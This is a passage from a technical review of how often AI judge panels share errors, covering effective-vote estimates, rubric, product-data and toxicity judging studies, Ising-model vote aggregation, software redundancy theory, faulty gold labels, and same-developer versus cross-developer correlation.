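### The comparison with people

Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled 100. Kohli reports that these panels are worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the judges, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to language models. The labels on MNLI came from 1,744 workers, who each labelled about 92 items on average, so no fixed group of people assessed every item.

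If the workers were about equally accurate, the simulated panels should have about the same average correlation as real ones, because two people picked at random from the same pool will miss an item together equally often whether or not the same two people judge the next item. But the simulated panels can't show how much real panels differ from one another, such as how similar the judgments of ten people with the same schooling would be.

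A more serious problem is that the gold label is the majority of the same 100 labels from which Kohli drew the human votes. A misreading shared by most people therefore counts as the correct answer, while one shared by most models counts as an error for all of them. If the models' majority had set the gold label instead, the models would have looked more independent. The results do show that models depart from the popular answer together more often than people do. Showing that people are more independent in general would require gold labels that neither group had supplied.

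### Newer judges

Several of the nine judges were already old when the study appeared. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released newer models since, and their mistakes might have been more independent.

Li and colleagues' September study used the same prompt and three datasets with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The full panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer on each dataset than Kohli's nine judges had. The formula for effective votes gives a mean φ of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the older judges. Only 42 of the 496 pairs of models share a developer, too few to account for the increase. The two panels also include different sets of developers, so the comparison does not prove that the same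 developers' models have grown more alike.

The newer models are stronger at most other tasks, but they averaged 66.0% on MNLI, slightly below the 67.5% of Kohli's judges. This is another reason to doubt that all of these disagreements with the crowd's label are mistakes. All 32 models missed the gold label on 38 MNLI items, 8 SNLI items and 4 AlphaNLI items.

One of Kohli's findings held on MNLI and AlphaNLI but not on SNLI. The best single model beat the vote of the 32 models by 3.4 points on MNLI and 0.5 points on AlphaNLI. On SNLI, the vote scored 86.5%, 1.2 points above the best single model.

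## Panels that score rubrics, product data and safety labels

Most judges score responses against a rubric, check statements against a text or flag harmful content. Labelling sentence pairs only loosely resembles this work, but three studies from 2026 tested judges on more similar tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had judges score essays, chat replies and long answers. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had them check product data for Amazon. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their dependence-aware methods on search relevance, toxic comments and summaries. The judges shared many errors in all three studies, but on the product data the panel still outperformed each of its members.

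### Rubric scores

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models and two decision models as judges. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their developers' cheaper ranges. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which work like classifiers, returning a probability for each permitted answer and writing no text. All five judges assessed the same 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks and divided into nine test sets. In two sets, the judges decide only whether a criterion is met. The other seven mostly use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, and their gold label is usually the average human rating, rounded to a level.

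On all seven sets with levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the gold label. The table gives the results for Jev and the three language models. Agreement is measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a difference of two levels four times as much as a difference of one. The last two columns show how often the language models repeated Jev's wrong answers, and how often they would have if their errors were independent.

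| Test set | Agreement between judges | Agreement with gold label | Jev's errors repeated | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 62.6% | 54.0% |
| FED (single chat replies) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 59.7% | 37.4% |
| FED (whole conversations) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 64.8% | 44.4% |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | 58.5% | 26.9% |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 67.5% | 33.3% |
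| USR (replies about a given fact) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 64.8% | 36.8% |
| USR (replies in a given persona) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 57.7% | 38.9% |

The two agreement columns are weak evidence of shared error, because noisy human ratings would also lower agreement with the gold label. On four of the six sets with several raters per item, the judges matched the gold label better than a single rater matched the average of the other raters.

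The repeated errors are more informative, provided the baseline allows for a shared tendency to score low. Luna, for example, gave 192 of the 258 ELLIPSE essays the lowest level for grammar. If Jev wrongly gives an essay that level, Luna will probably do the same, whatever the essay is like. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore count how often Luna gives the same wrong answer on all the other texts with the same criterion and gold label. If it does so on 70% of them, they expect it to repeat 70% of Jev's errors of that kind. Only repetition above this rate counts as evidence that the judges err on the same texts.

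The baseline can't correct for real differences between texts with the same label. Nearly half of the ELLIPSE labels come from two ratings whose average fell on a half level, such as 2.5, and the researchers rounded these averages up. An essay rated 2 and 3 therefore gets the same label as one rated 3 and 3, and all the judges may reasonably score the first essay lower.

The language models were much more likely to repeat the errors that the decision models made most confidently. Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven sets, which gave 84 errors and 252 language-model verdicts for each decision model. The three language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of these verdicts, against 50.3% expected, and the Decider's in 86.5%, against 47.9% expected. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated Jev's answer in 94.8%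 of verdicts and the Decider's in 79.8%.

These percentages describe selected errors, some of which may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. On one USR set, the human raters passed all 18 replies on whether they used a given fact well, although no fact had been given. Jev failed 16 of the replies, and each language model failed 12 or 13. Failing them seems the better reading of the criterion.

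The pattern also appeared on HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions, where physicians had supplied the labels. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts on its most confident errors, against 10 expected, and the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of those 12 items. (Most items had only two physicians, and the sample excluded ties, so unanimity was common.)

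Judges that write no reasoning may have learned from the same material as judges that do, which could explain why they make some of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch disclose that the Decider is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, itself a language model, and that its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of Luna, to label synthetic examples. Perplexity does not state how many of these examples it used, and the training data also include human labels from HelpSteer2. TypeSafe has not disclosed what Jev learned from. The study shows that a different design is not enough to make errors independent, but it can't show how a judge trained on separate data would behave.

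### Essays that the judges marked too low

ELLIPSE consists of essays by school-age learners of English. Jev matched the gold label on 13.4% of the ratings, Luna on 14.1%, DeepSeek on 15.0% and Gemini on 29.8%, while two trained raters matched each other on 51.4%. Nearly all of the judges' wrong ratings were too low. Raising every rating by one level would have increased Jev's agreement with the gold label to 50.4% and Gemini's to 59.6%. Because all four judges share this common-mode error, a vote among them can't remove it, but a simple correction estimated from labelled essays could remove much of it.

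Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned to compare each essay with other learners' essays, while the judges read a rubric that describes the top level as native-like. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the Decider, which had the same rubric and matched the gold label on 47.1% of the ratings.

The Decider's results on ELLIPSE are the exception to the pattern of repeated errors. The language models gave 36 verdicts on its most confident errors, and all 36 were wrong. Only 16 repeated the Decider's answer, slightly fewer than the 19.5 expected, and the other 20 were even further below the gold label. On a scale with several levels, counting only identical wrong answers can therefore make judges look independent when they share a failure.

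The all-wrong rate does include such cases. Jev and the three language models were all wrong on 64.0% of the ELLIPSE ratings, and the rate was 45.8% with the Decider in Jev's place. On the other sets with levels, the rate ranged from 12% to 32%, depending on the set and the decision model.

### What combining the judges gained

Decision models are cheap. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, depending on the model and the settings, which makes a decision model an obvious first stage for a cascade that passes its least confident verdicts to a language model. The gain over using the language model alone is

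gain = share of items kept × (decision model's accuracy on them − language model's accuracy on them)

The decision model keeps the items on which it is most confident, and the language models repeated its errors most often on these items. Jev was right and the language model wrong on few of the kept items, at most 14 in the best cascade on any set with levels.

Cascades that began with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 percentage points when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the rest. Cascades that began with the Decider gained at most 1.2 points, partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets. However, a cascade that began with Jev and was tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model on seven of the nine sets, usually with slightly lower accuracy.

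When the three language models voted, their median verdict never beat the best single judge, and on ELLIPSE it was 12.8 points less accurate than Gemini. Even with a decision model as a fourth voter, the panel never did significantly better than the best judge. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best judge using the same items on which they compared it with the panels, so the comparisons somewhat favour that judge.

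The Amazon study, by Scarinci and colleagues, had a better result. Its judges read a product description and a claimed attribute, then decided whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or left it unknown. If the description says a laptop stand has a silver finish but gives no weight, the colour silver is correct, black is incorrect and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. The study used one model from each of seven families, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3, and gave each model three prompts, making 21 judges. All 21 assessed 12,726 products in four languages.

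| Judges | Number of judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

With a mean φ of 0.36, the 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. φ was higher between prompts of one model than between model families. The vote of all 21 was still 92.1% accurate, about three points higher than the best single judge.

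These results are compatible, because even two or three independent votes can improve accuracy considerably. A majority of three independent judges, each right 88% of the time, would be right on 96% of items, which is close to what the 21 judges achieved. If all 21 had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on fewer than one item in 100,000. Correlation removed most of this potential gain, but the panel still scored 7.2 points above its average member, while the best judge scored only 4.1 points above that average. Kohli's panel on MNLI gained less over its average member and only matched its best judge.

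The panel's advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it appears, because the panel's votes helped determine the gold labels. A program had generated each product text with an intended label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert decided the rest. The panel was therefore always counted as correct on the accepted labels, and any single judge that disagreed with them was counted as wrong.

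An expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. From this, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.1% of all the products have a wrong accepted label, which would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge would overtake the panel only if it had been right on roughly half or more of those products, where most of the panel was wrong. That seems unlikely when the judges' errors are this correlated, so the panel probably still leads, but by less.

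Unanimous verdicts were also more reliable than on MNLI, where 9.1% of them were wrong. The expert overturned none of the 100 in the sample, though with a sample of this size the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Any method that treats dependent votes as independent, as Dawid–Skene does, produces overconfident estimates. Suppose the two possible labels are equally likely and three judges are each right 80% of the time. One vote for "toxic" makes the odds 4 to 1 that the label is correct. If the judges err independently, three such votes raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the judges are copies, the second and third votes add no information, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A method that assumes independence gives 98.5% in both cases.

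Balasubramanian and colleagues correct for this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets line up. In their version, every judge has a number h for its own tendency to vote yes, and every pair of judges has a coupling W. If J is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

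where the second sum runs over all pairs. A coupling of zero means that one judge's vote has no effect on the odds of the other's, once the true label and the remaining votes are known. A positive coupling means that a yes from one judge multiplies the other's odds of voting yes by e to the power W. The strongest coupling they found, between two Claude models on toxic comments, was 0.69, which doubles the odds. Much weaker couplings can still matter in a large panel. If nine judges have voted yes and each has a coupling of 0.375 with the tenth, they multiply its odds by about 29.

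In their three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 nearly always vote together and judge 2 usually votes differently. On one item, judge 1 votes no while judges 2 and 3 vote yes. Assuming independence, the judges' individual error rates give a 96.8% probability that the true label is yes. The correct figure is 3.8%, because this unusual pattern occurs 25 times as often when the label is no. The example proves that this mistake is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Its couplings range from 2.7 to 4.8 in size, far stronger than any in the real data, and the pattern would appear on only about one item in 400.

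The practical test used ten judges from four developers: three Claude models, two of OpenAI's open-weight models, three Llama models and two DeepSeek models. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The method needs no gold labels, because it estimates the couplings between judges much as Dawid–Skene estimates individual error rates. One version uses the same couplings whether the correct answer is yes or no, and the other estimates a separate set for each answer.

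| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, shared couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising version beat the weighted vote by 9.2 points on relevance, 9.8 on toxicity and 6.9 on summaries. These gains are much larger than those Kohli got from accuracy weights or Dawid–Skene, and they count against Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme could recover more from a correlated panel. With shared couplings, the couplings cancel out of the comparison between the two labels, so the Ising method's final rule is also a weighted vote, with a weight for each judge and a threshold. The improvement therefore came from choosing the weights and threshold better.

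Some of the improvement may have come from the threshold alone. About half of the summaries were accurate, so a plain majority vote, which was right on 56.1% of them, did little better than chance. The judges probably shared a bias towards one verdict, as the essay judges did towards low scores, and a different threshold can correct that. The comparison covers only methods of combining votes, so it doesn't show whether the improved panels beat their best member.

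When the coupling between judges differs by true label, their agreement can reveal that label. On summaries, the judges' votes were nearly independent when the summary was bad and strongly coupled when it was good. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that agreement can be the only useful information in an extreme case, where each judge votes yes half the time under either label but the votes are correlated under only one. A method that ignores dependence gets no information from such votes, however many judges there are, while one that models it approaches perfect accuracy as judges are added.

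### Differences between the tasks

On several of these tasks, the judges seem to have trouble telling neighbouring categories apart. They rated essays a level too low, and four fifths of the product panel's errors confused "unknown" with another label. Kohli's judges similarly chose "contradiction" where people had chosen another label. A written definition seldom settles exactly where the boundary between two categories lies, and judges that interpret it the same way will miss the same items.

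The product task leaves less room for interpretation, because the judge compares a claim with a given text. Even the weakest of the 21 judges was right on 76% of products. Rubric scores depend more on the standards of particular raters, and the judges differed more in how closely they matched those standards. On ELLIPSE, Gemini was about twice as accurate as Luna or DeepSeek, but those two together could outvote it.

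The amount of dependence is harder to compare. Scarinci and colleagues' figure of 2.6 effective votes is close to Shu's 2.61 for code and slightly above Kohli's figures. Repeat rates and couplings are on different scales, and neither can be converted into effective votes without the judges' individual verdicts.

The errors the judges had to find also had different origins. In the rubric study, people and chatbots had written the texts for other purposes. Amazon's program was designed to produce product texts that contradicted the claimed attribute, and the inaccurate summaries were synthetic texts made to resemble accurate ones. Neither of these two sets was built around known weaknesses of the judges, but the summaries are a borderline case of ordinary data.

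## Shared difficulty, faulty labels and shared mistakes

Most of the studies so far found that judges from different developers make many of the same errors. Two judges can both be wrong on an item because they learned the same falsehood, but also because the item is hard for any judge or its gold label is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these causes using φ, and have only partly managed to separate them by other means. Much of the theory comes from software engineering, where people had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently.

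### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program. All the versions run on the same input, and the majority output counts as correct. The method assumes that these programs will also fail independently, much as mixed panels rely on judges from different developers making different errors.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 random tests, the programs all ran on the same million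 random inputs. A run counted as a failure if the program crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

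Many of these joint failures involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If they had failed independently, they would have failed together on less than one input on average, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, the specification required the programs to test whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed.

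A shared misconception doesn't always make programs fail on the same inputs, though. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when a computer rounds numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but this fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

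Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They also suggested that testing may catch unusual faults more easily than common ones, leaving finished programs with the faults many people make. They thought a flawed specification was unlikely, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Errors in the gold program can't explain the results either, because such errors would normally have made nearly all 27 programs appear to fail at once, and no more than eight ever did.

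### Varying difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs by independent developers will generally fail together if some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the share of all the programs that developers might write that would fail on it. If two programs are chosen at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is therefore the average of θ², which equals

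P(both wrong) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero if θ is the same for every input and positive otherwise, so programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. This result is an average over possible pairs of programs, and two particular programs may fail together less often.

The same calculation applies to judges and gives φ = (variance of θ) / [p(1 − p)], where p is their average error rate. Suppose two judges assess 900 easy items, on which each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and 100 hard items, on which each has a 55% chance. On any given item, the judges err independently.

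| Items | Number | Expected errors by each judge | Expected joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 55 | 30.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 32.5 |

Each judge is wrong on 10% of all items, so if their errors were independent across all items, the expected number of joint errors would be 10. It is 32.5, and φ is 0.25, even though the judges err independently within each group.

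In this example, a majority of three judges is wrong on 6.4% of items and a majority of five on 6.0%, but a majority of nine is wrong on 6.2%. As the panel grows further, its error rate rises towards 10%, because a large panel is almost certain to be wrong on every hard item. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions were better than any larger number. In another, it took 17 versions to reach the reliability that five would have if they failed independently.

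Differences in item difficulty could also produce correlations as high as those in real panels. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about a third of the MNLI items and had a mean φ of 0.39. Hypothetical judges with a 3% chance of error on half of the items and a 62% chance on the other half would have a φ of about 0.4, even if their errors were otherwise independent.

But "difficulty" is broad in this result. θ is high whenever most programs or judges would be wrong, whether because the task is complicated or because nearly everyone believes the same falsehood. The theorem shows that shared errors don't require copying or communication, but not why particular items cause so many errors.

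Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to developers who use different methods and may therefore find different inputs hard. Their extension replaces the variance of θ with the covariance between the two groups' difficulty levels. Suppose a second developer's judge has the same error rates as before but finds a different 100 items hard. The two judges would share only 7.5 errors, fewer than the 10 expected under independence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that a negative covariance makes a system more reliable than independent failures would. People who mix developers hope for something close to this, but whether they get it depends on whether the developers' models really do find different items hard.

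### Faulty gold labels

A wrong gold label has a similar effect. Every judge that gives the right verdict is marked wrong, so good judges appear to make the same mistake. The table shows how correlated two judges' errors would appear if the judges erred independently on two-way verdicts and 5% of the gold labels were wrong.

| True error rate of each judge | Apparent error rate | Apparent φ |
|---|---|---|
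| 20% | 23.0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.45 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 0.69 |

The judges have no real tendency to err together in any row, but φ rises steeply as they improve. Faulty labels can therefore make stronger models appear to err more alike. This effect probably explains little of the trend on the 2025 leaderboards, where models made many more mistakes. For example, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 51% of one set of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Faulty labels are a more serious problem for current models on benchmarks where they are almost always right, since wrong labels may then account for most of their apparent errors.

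### Correlation across items and independence on one item

The Fermi-estimation study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measures how far shared error depends on the question. The researchers collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models. They measured error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1, and divided each error into three parts:

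error = model's overall bias + model's further error on this question + random part of this answer

When the model's average error on a question was subtracted from its repeated answers to that question, the remaining errors had correlations of −0.01 to 0.03, so the random parts were almost exactly independent. Yet the correlations across questions were 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between models.

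These findings are compatible. Suppose a model's answers to a question average 100 times too high and vary independently around that value. Averaging 30 of them removes most of the variation but leaves the estimate about 100 times too high. In the experiment, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had varied around the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

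For the same reason, independence given the item gives little reassurance about a judge panel. A judge that always returns the same verdict on an item has no random variation to correlate with another judge's. Judges that run separately will normally be independent in this sense, even if they tend to be wrong on the same items.

One exception in the study arose because some models had received different prompts in different runs. Before the researchers accounted for this, errors in answers from the same run had a correlation of up to 0.65 on a given question. Judges that share a badly worded instruction could likewise make related errors on items they would otherwise judge correctly.

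The researchers also let the models see one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, the spread of answers within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the part of the error tied to each question had hardly changed. Discussion had therefore removed most of the disagreement that might have warned a user about this error.

### The search for a cause

The study found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This shared tendency explained a median of only 17% of the variance in a model's average error from question to question. After the researchers removed its effect, the average errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

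They also tested whether arithmetic mistakes were responsible. In one experiment, models listed the quantities to multiply and a calculator did the multiplication. Average error increased by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The researchers conclude that the models were choosing the wrong quantities. Removing a suspected cause is more informative than finding another correlation, but this experiment doesn't show why different models choose badly on the same questions.

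To check for faulty labels, the researchers looked for questions on which the models largely agreed but differed from the answer key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They found 29 such questions, or 5.5% of the total. The answers to four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical size of the models' average error on a question by 5.3%.

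This is good evidence that label errors were not the main cause, but it isn't a precise estimate of their effect. The search would also flag a question if all the models gave the same wrong answer, and it would miss an error in the answer key if the models disagreed with one another. The models were also fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and did not use extended reasoning, so the proportions may differ for current judges.

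### Controls for difficulty and attractive wrong answers

To test whether question difficulty explained why CAPA rose with accuracy, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average similarity was only slightly higher in the hardest group.

The check shows that models were also similar on easier questions. But it averages over models of all abilities, so it doesn't show whether stronger models were more alike than weaker ones on equally difficult questions. A better test would repeat the comparison between weak and strong models within each group. CAPA's assumption that wrong answers are evenly spread may also have contributed to the increase on the hardest questions.

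When researchers define difficulty by the models' own results, a question that most models miss because of a popular falsehood counts as hard. Controlling for difficulty may then remove some of the shared mistakes that researchers want to measure. Kohli's control used human disagreement instead, which avoids this problem but misses difficulty that affects only models.

The chance baseline that Tieman and Markou use allows for attractive wrong options by drawing on the other models' wrong answers to each question. If B is the number of these answers and b the number that chose a particular wrong option, the probability that two of them match is

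h = Σ b(b − 1) / [B(B − 1)]

where the sum runs over the wrong options. For example, if 14 of 20 wrong answers chose one option, four chose another and two chose a third, h is (14 × 13 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) = 0.52. An even spread over three options would give 0.33.

They then calculate how often two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ would give the same wrong answer by chance, among the questions that at least one of them misses:

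expected rate = average of h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

Judges A and B in the earlier example were each wrong on 10% of questions. If h averages 0.52, the expected rate is 2.7%, compared with an actual rate of 18.75%. The excess is 0.165 of the largest possible excess. It would be 0.173 if wrong answers were spread evenly, so the correction makes little difference for this pair, and most of their excess comes from missing the same questions.

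In the real data, an excess remained after the correction. Tieman and Markou divided pairs of models into five groups by how differently they generate text. Across ten benchmarks, the excess averaged 0.167 for the most similar group and 0.086 for the least similar. Attractive wrong options therefore don't account for all the shared error. But the formula assumes that a model is equally likely to miss any question, so some of the excess comes from differences in difficulty.

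To separate shared mistakes from question difficulty, Tieman and Markou also looked only at cases where two models were both wrong, and measured how often they gave the same answer. Pairs that generated text more differently agreed slightly less often, after controls for attractive options, accuracy and similarity of meaning (correlation −0.14, interval −0.25 to −0.03). Difficulty that is equal for all models can't explain why some pairs of similar accuracy agree more than others. The result is therefore modest evidence that some pairs share mistakes for reasons specific to those pairs, but it is little evidence about falsehoods that almost all models treat as true.

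### Different causes and different remedies

Someone who only wants to know how often a panel's vote will be wrong doesn't need to separate difficulty from shared beliefs, but does need to correct wrong labels, because a vote that contradicts a wrong label may be right. Correcting them matters most when the judges are so accurate that wrong labels account for a large share of their apparent errors.

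The best way to reduce shared errors depends on their cause. If judges are unsure about a hard item and each has a 50% chance of being wrong, nine of them will usually split, so the user can send the item to a person or a stronger judge. If each judge instead has a 95% chance of accepting a popular falsehood, all nine will accept it 63% of the time. A rule that sends only split votes for review will miss most of these errors, and adding similar judges won't help. Catching them requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a reliable source, the result of running a program, or human checks on a sample of unanimous verdicts.

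Researchers who want to know whether certain models are unusually alike need accurate labels and a baseline that accounts for question difficulty and attractive wrong options. Otherwise, they may mistake a feature of the test for a similarity between the models.

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers do not rely on redundancy alone to protect against design faults shared by several components. The designers also look for ways all the components could fail together, then change the design to prevent them. The equivalent for a judge panel is to read the items on which every judge disagreed with the label and find out whether the label was wrong or, if not, what misled the judges.

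## Same developer versus different developers

Panels combine models from different developers on the assumption that two models from one developer share mistakes that another developer's model would avoid. Six studies have figures that can test this, and nearly all of them show more shared errors between models from the same developer. The difference is usually small, though, and in the study that examined it most closely, having the same developer barely affected how often two models accepted the same false claim.

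### The measured differences

The studies use different statistics, so the rows below are comparable only where the statistic is the same.

| Study and test | Statistic | Same family | Different families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | φ | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.047 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | φ | – | – | 0.109 |
| Chen, mix of easier benchmarks | φ | 0.528 | 0.459 | 0.069 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | φ | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.022 |
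| Scarinci and colleagues, product data | φ (same model, different prompts) | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | φ on false claims | 0.364 | 0.256 | 0.108 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | φ on false claims | 0.421 | 0.353 | 0.068 |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face, same company | Agreement when both are wrong | – | – | 0.066 |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face, same base architecture | Agreement when both are wrong | – | – | 0.076 |
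| Kim and colleagues, HELM, same company | Agreement when both are wrong | – | – | 0.022 |
| Kim and colleagues, résumés, same company | Correlation of rating errors | – | – | 0.021 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, relevance | Ising coupling | 0.397 to 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.022 to 0.100 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, toxicity | Ising coupling | 0.441 to 0.572 | 0.296 | 0.145 to 0.276 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, summaries | Ising coupling | 0.098 to 0.316 | 0.111 | −0.013 to 0.205 |

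The figures from Kim and colleagues are regression coefficients, which give the difference between pairs of equal accuracy. The ranges in the last three rows cover the averages for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models.

Apart from the product data, φ is 0.02 to 0.11 lower for judges from different developers than for judges from the same developer, and it is still at least 70% as high wherever both values are known. A panel of nine judges would have 2.0 effective votes if every pair were as correlated as Kohli's same-family pairs, and 2.2 if every pair had the cross-family average correlation.

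Even that difference is uncertain, because Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs: GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini (0.437) and the two Llama 4 models (0.435). The correlations for the 36 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.11, so two pairs picked at random could easily average 0.05 above the rest. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564).

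Kohli also tried keeping only the most accurate judge from each family. The remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven. By the formula for effective votes, their mean φ was 0.44, as high as within the two families. Kohli attributes this to the best judges making errors on the same hard items. The result also depends on which judges were dropped. Keeping one judge per developer excluded Llama 4 Scout, which contributed most to the panel's independence. Its φ with Gemini was 0.16, the lowest of any pair, and removing it from the full panel reduced the effective votes more than removing any other judge.

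Chen's 15 models include three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which gives nine same-family pairs. Chen found a larger difference between same-family and different-family pairs on the mix of benchmarks than on MMLU-Pro, and suggests that a developer's models specialise in ways that show up mainly across subjects. But models in the same family can differ greatly in ability, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do. Models of unequal ability tend to make less similar mistakes, so the comparison may understate the effect of a shared developer. Chen also repeated the analysis of questions that every model got wrong, using one model per developer, and still found more of these questions than the pairwise correlations predicted. Shared developers therefore can't fully explain why the models fail on the same questions.

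The regressions by Kim and colleagues control for accuracy, so they account for accuracy differences between models from the same developer. On HELM, when two models are both wrong, they agree 2.2 percentage points more often if they come from the same company. This is less than half the increase associated with one standard deviation of extra accuracy in one model. On Hugging Face, the same-company increase is 6.6 points, several times the effect of accuracy. The company probably matters more there because many of the models are adapted from the same public weights. On the résumé data, the same-company coefficient is not statistically significant.

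Kim and colleagues' simulated labour market gave a similar result. When every firm used a model from the same company, slightly more applicants got no interviews than when firms picked models at random. The same happened when firms used the latest models from five companies. Both effects were small compared with the effect of giving every firm the same model.

The largest gap in φ comes from the product data, where each "family" is one model with three prompts. The 0.53 therefore measures how much a model's errors persist across reworded prompts, not how similar two different models from one developer are.

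On a conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues state that couplings within families consistently exceed those between families. This holds for eight of their nine family averages, which omit the pair of OpenAI models. The exception is DeepSeek on summaries, at 0.098 against 0.111 between families. There is only one pair of DeepSeek models, so both this exception and DeepSeek's top position on the other two tasks may be noise. The poster also counts four Claude models, which would make 11 judges instead of the stated ten, but this looks like a slip because the paper lists three.

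### Fifteen models and their probes

Gorbett and colleagues asked whether lower correlation between families leads to fewer shared errors. They used 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters: five Llama, five Qwen, three Gemma, one OLMo and one GPT-J. The models assessed claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, entailment between sentences, and the sentiment of film reviews. Not every model ran on every dataset, so there are 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

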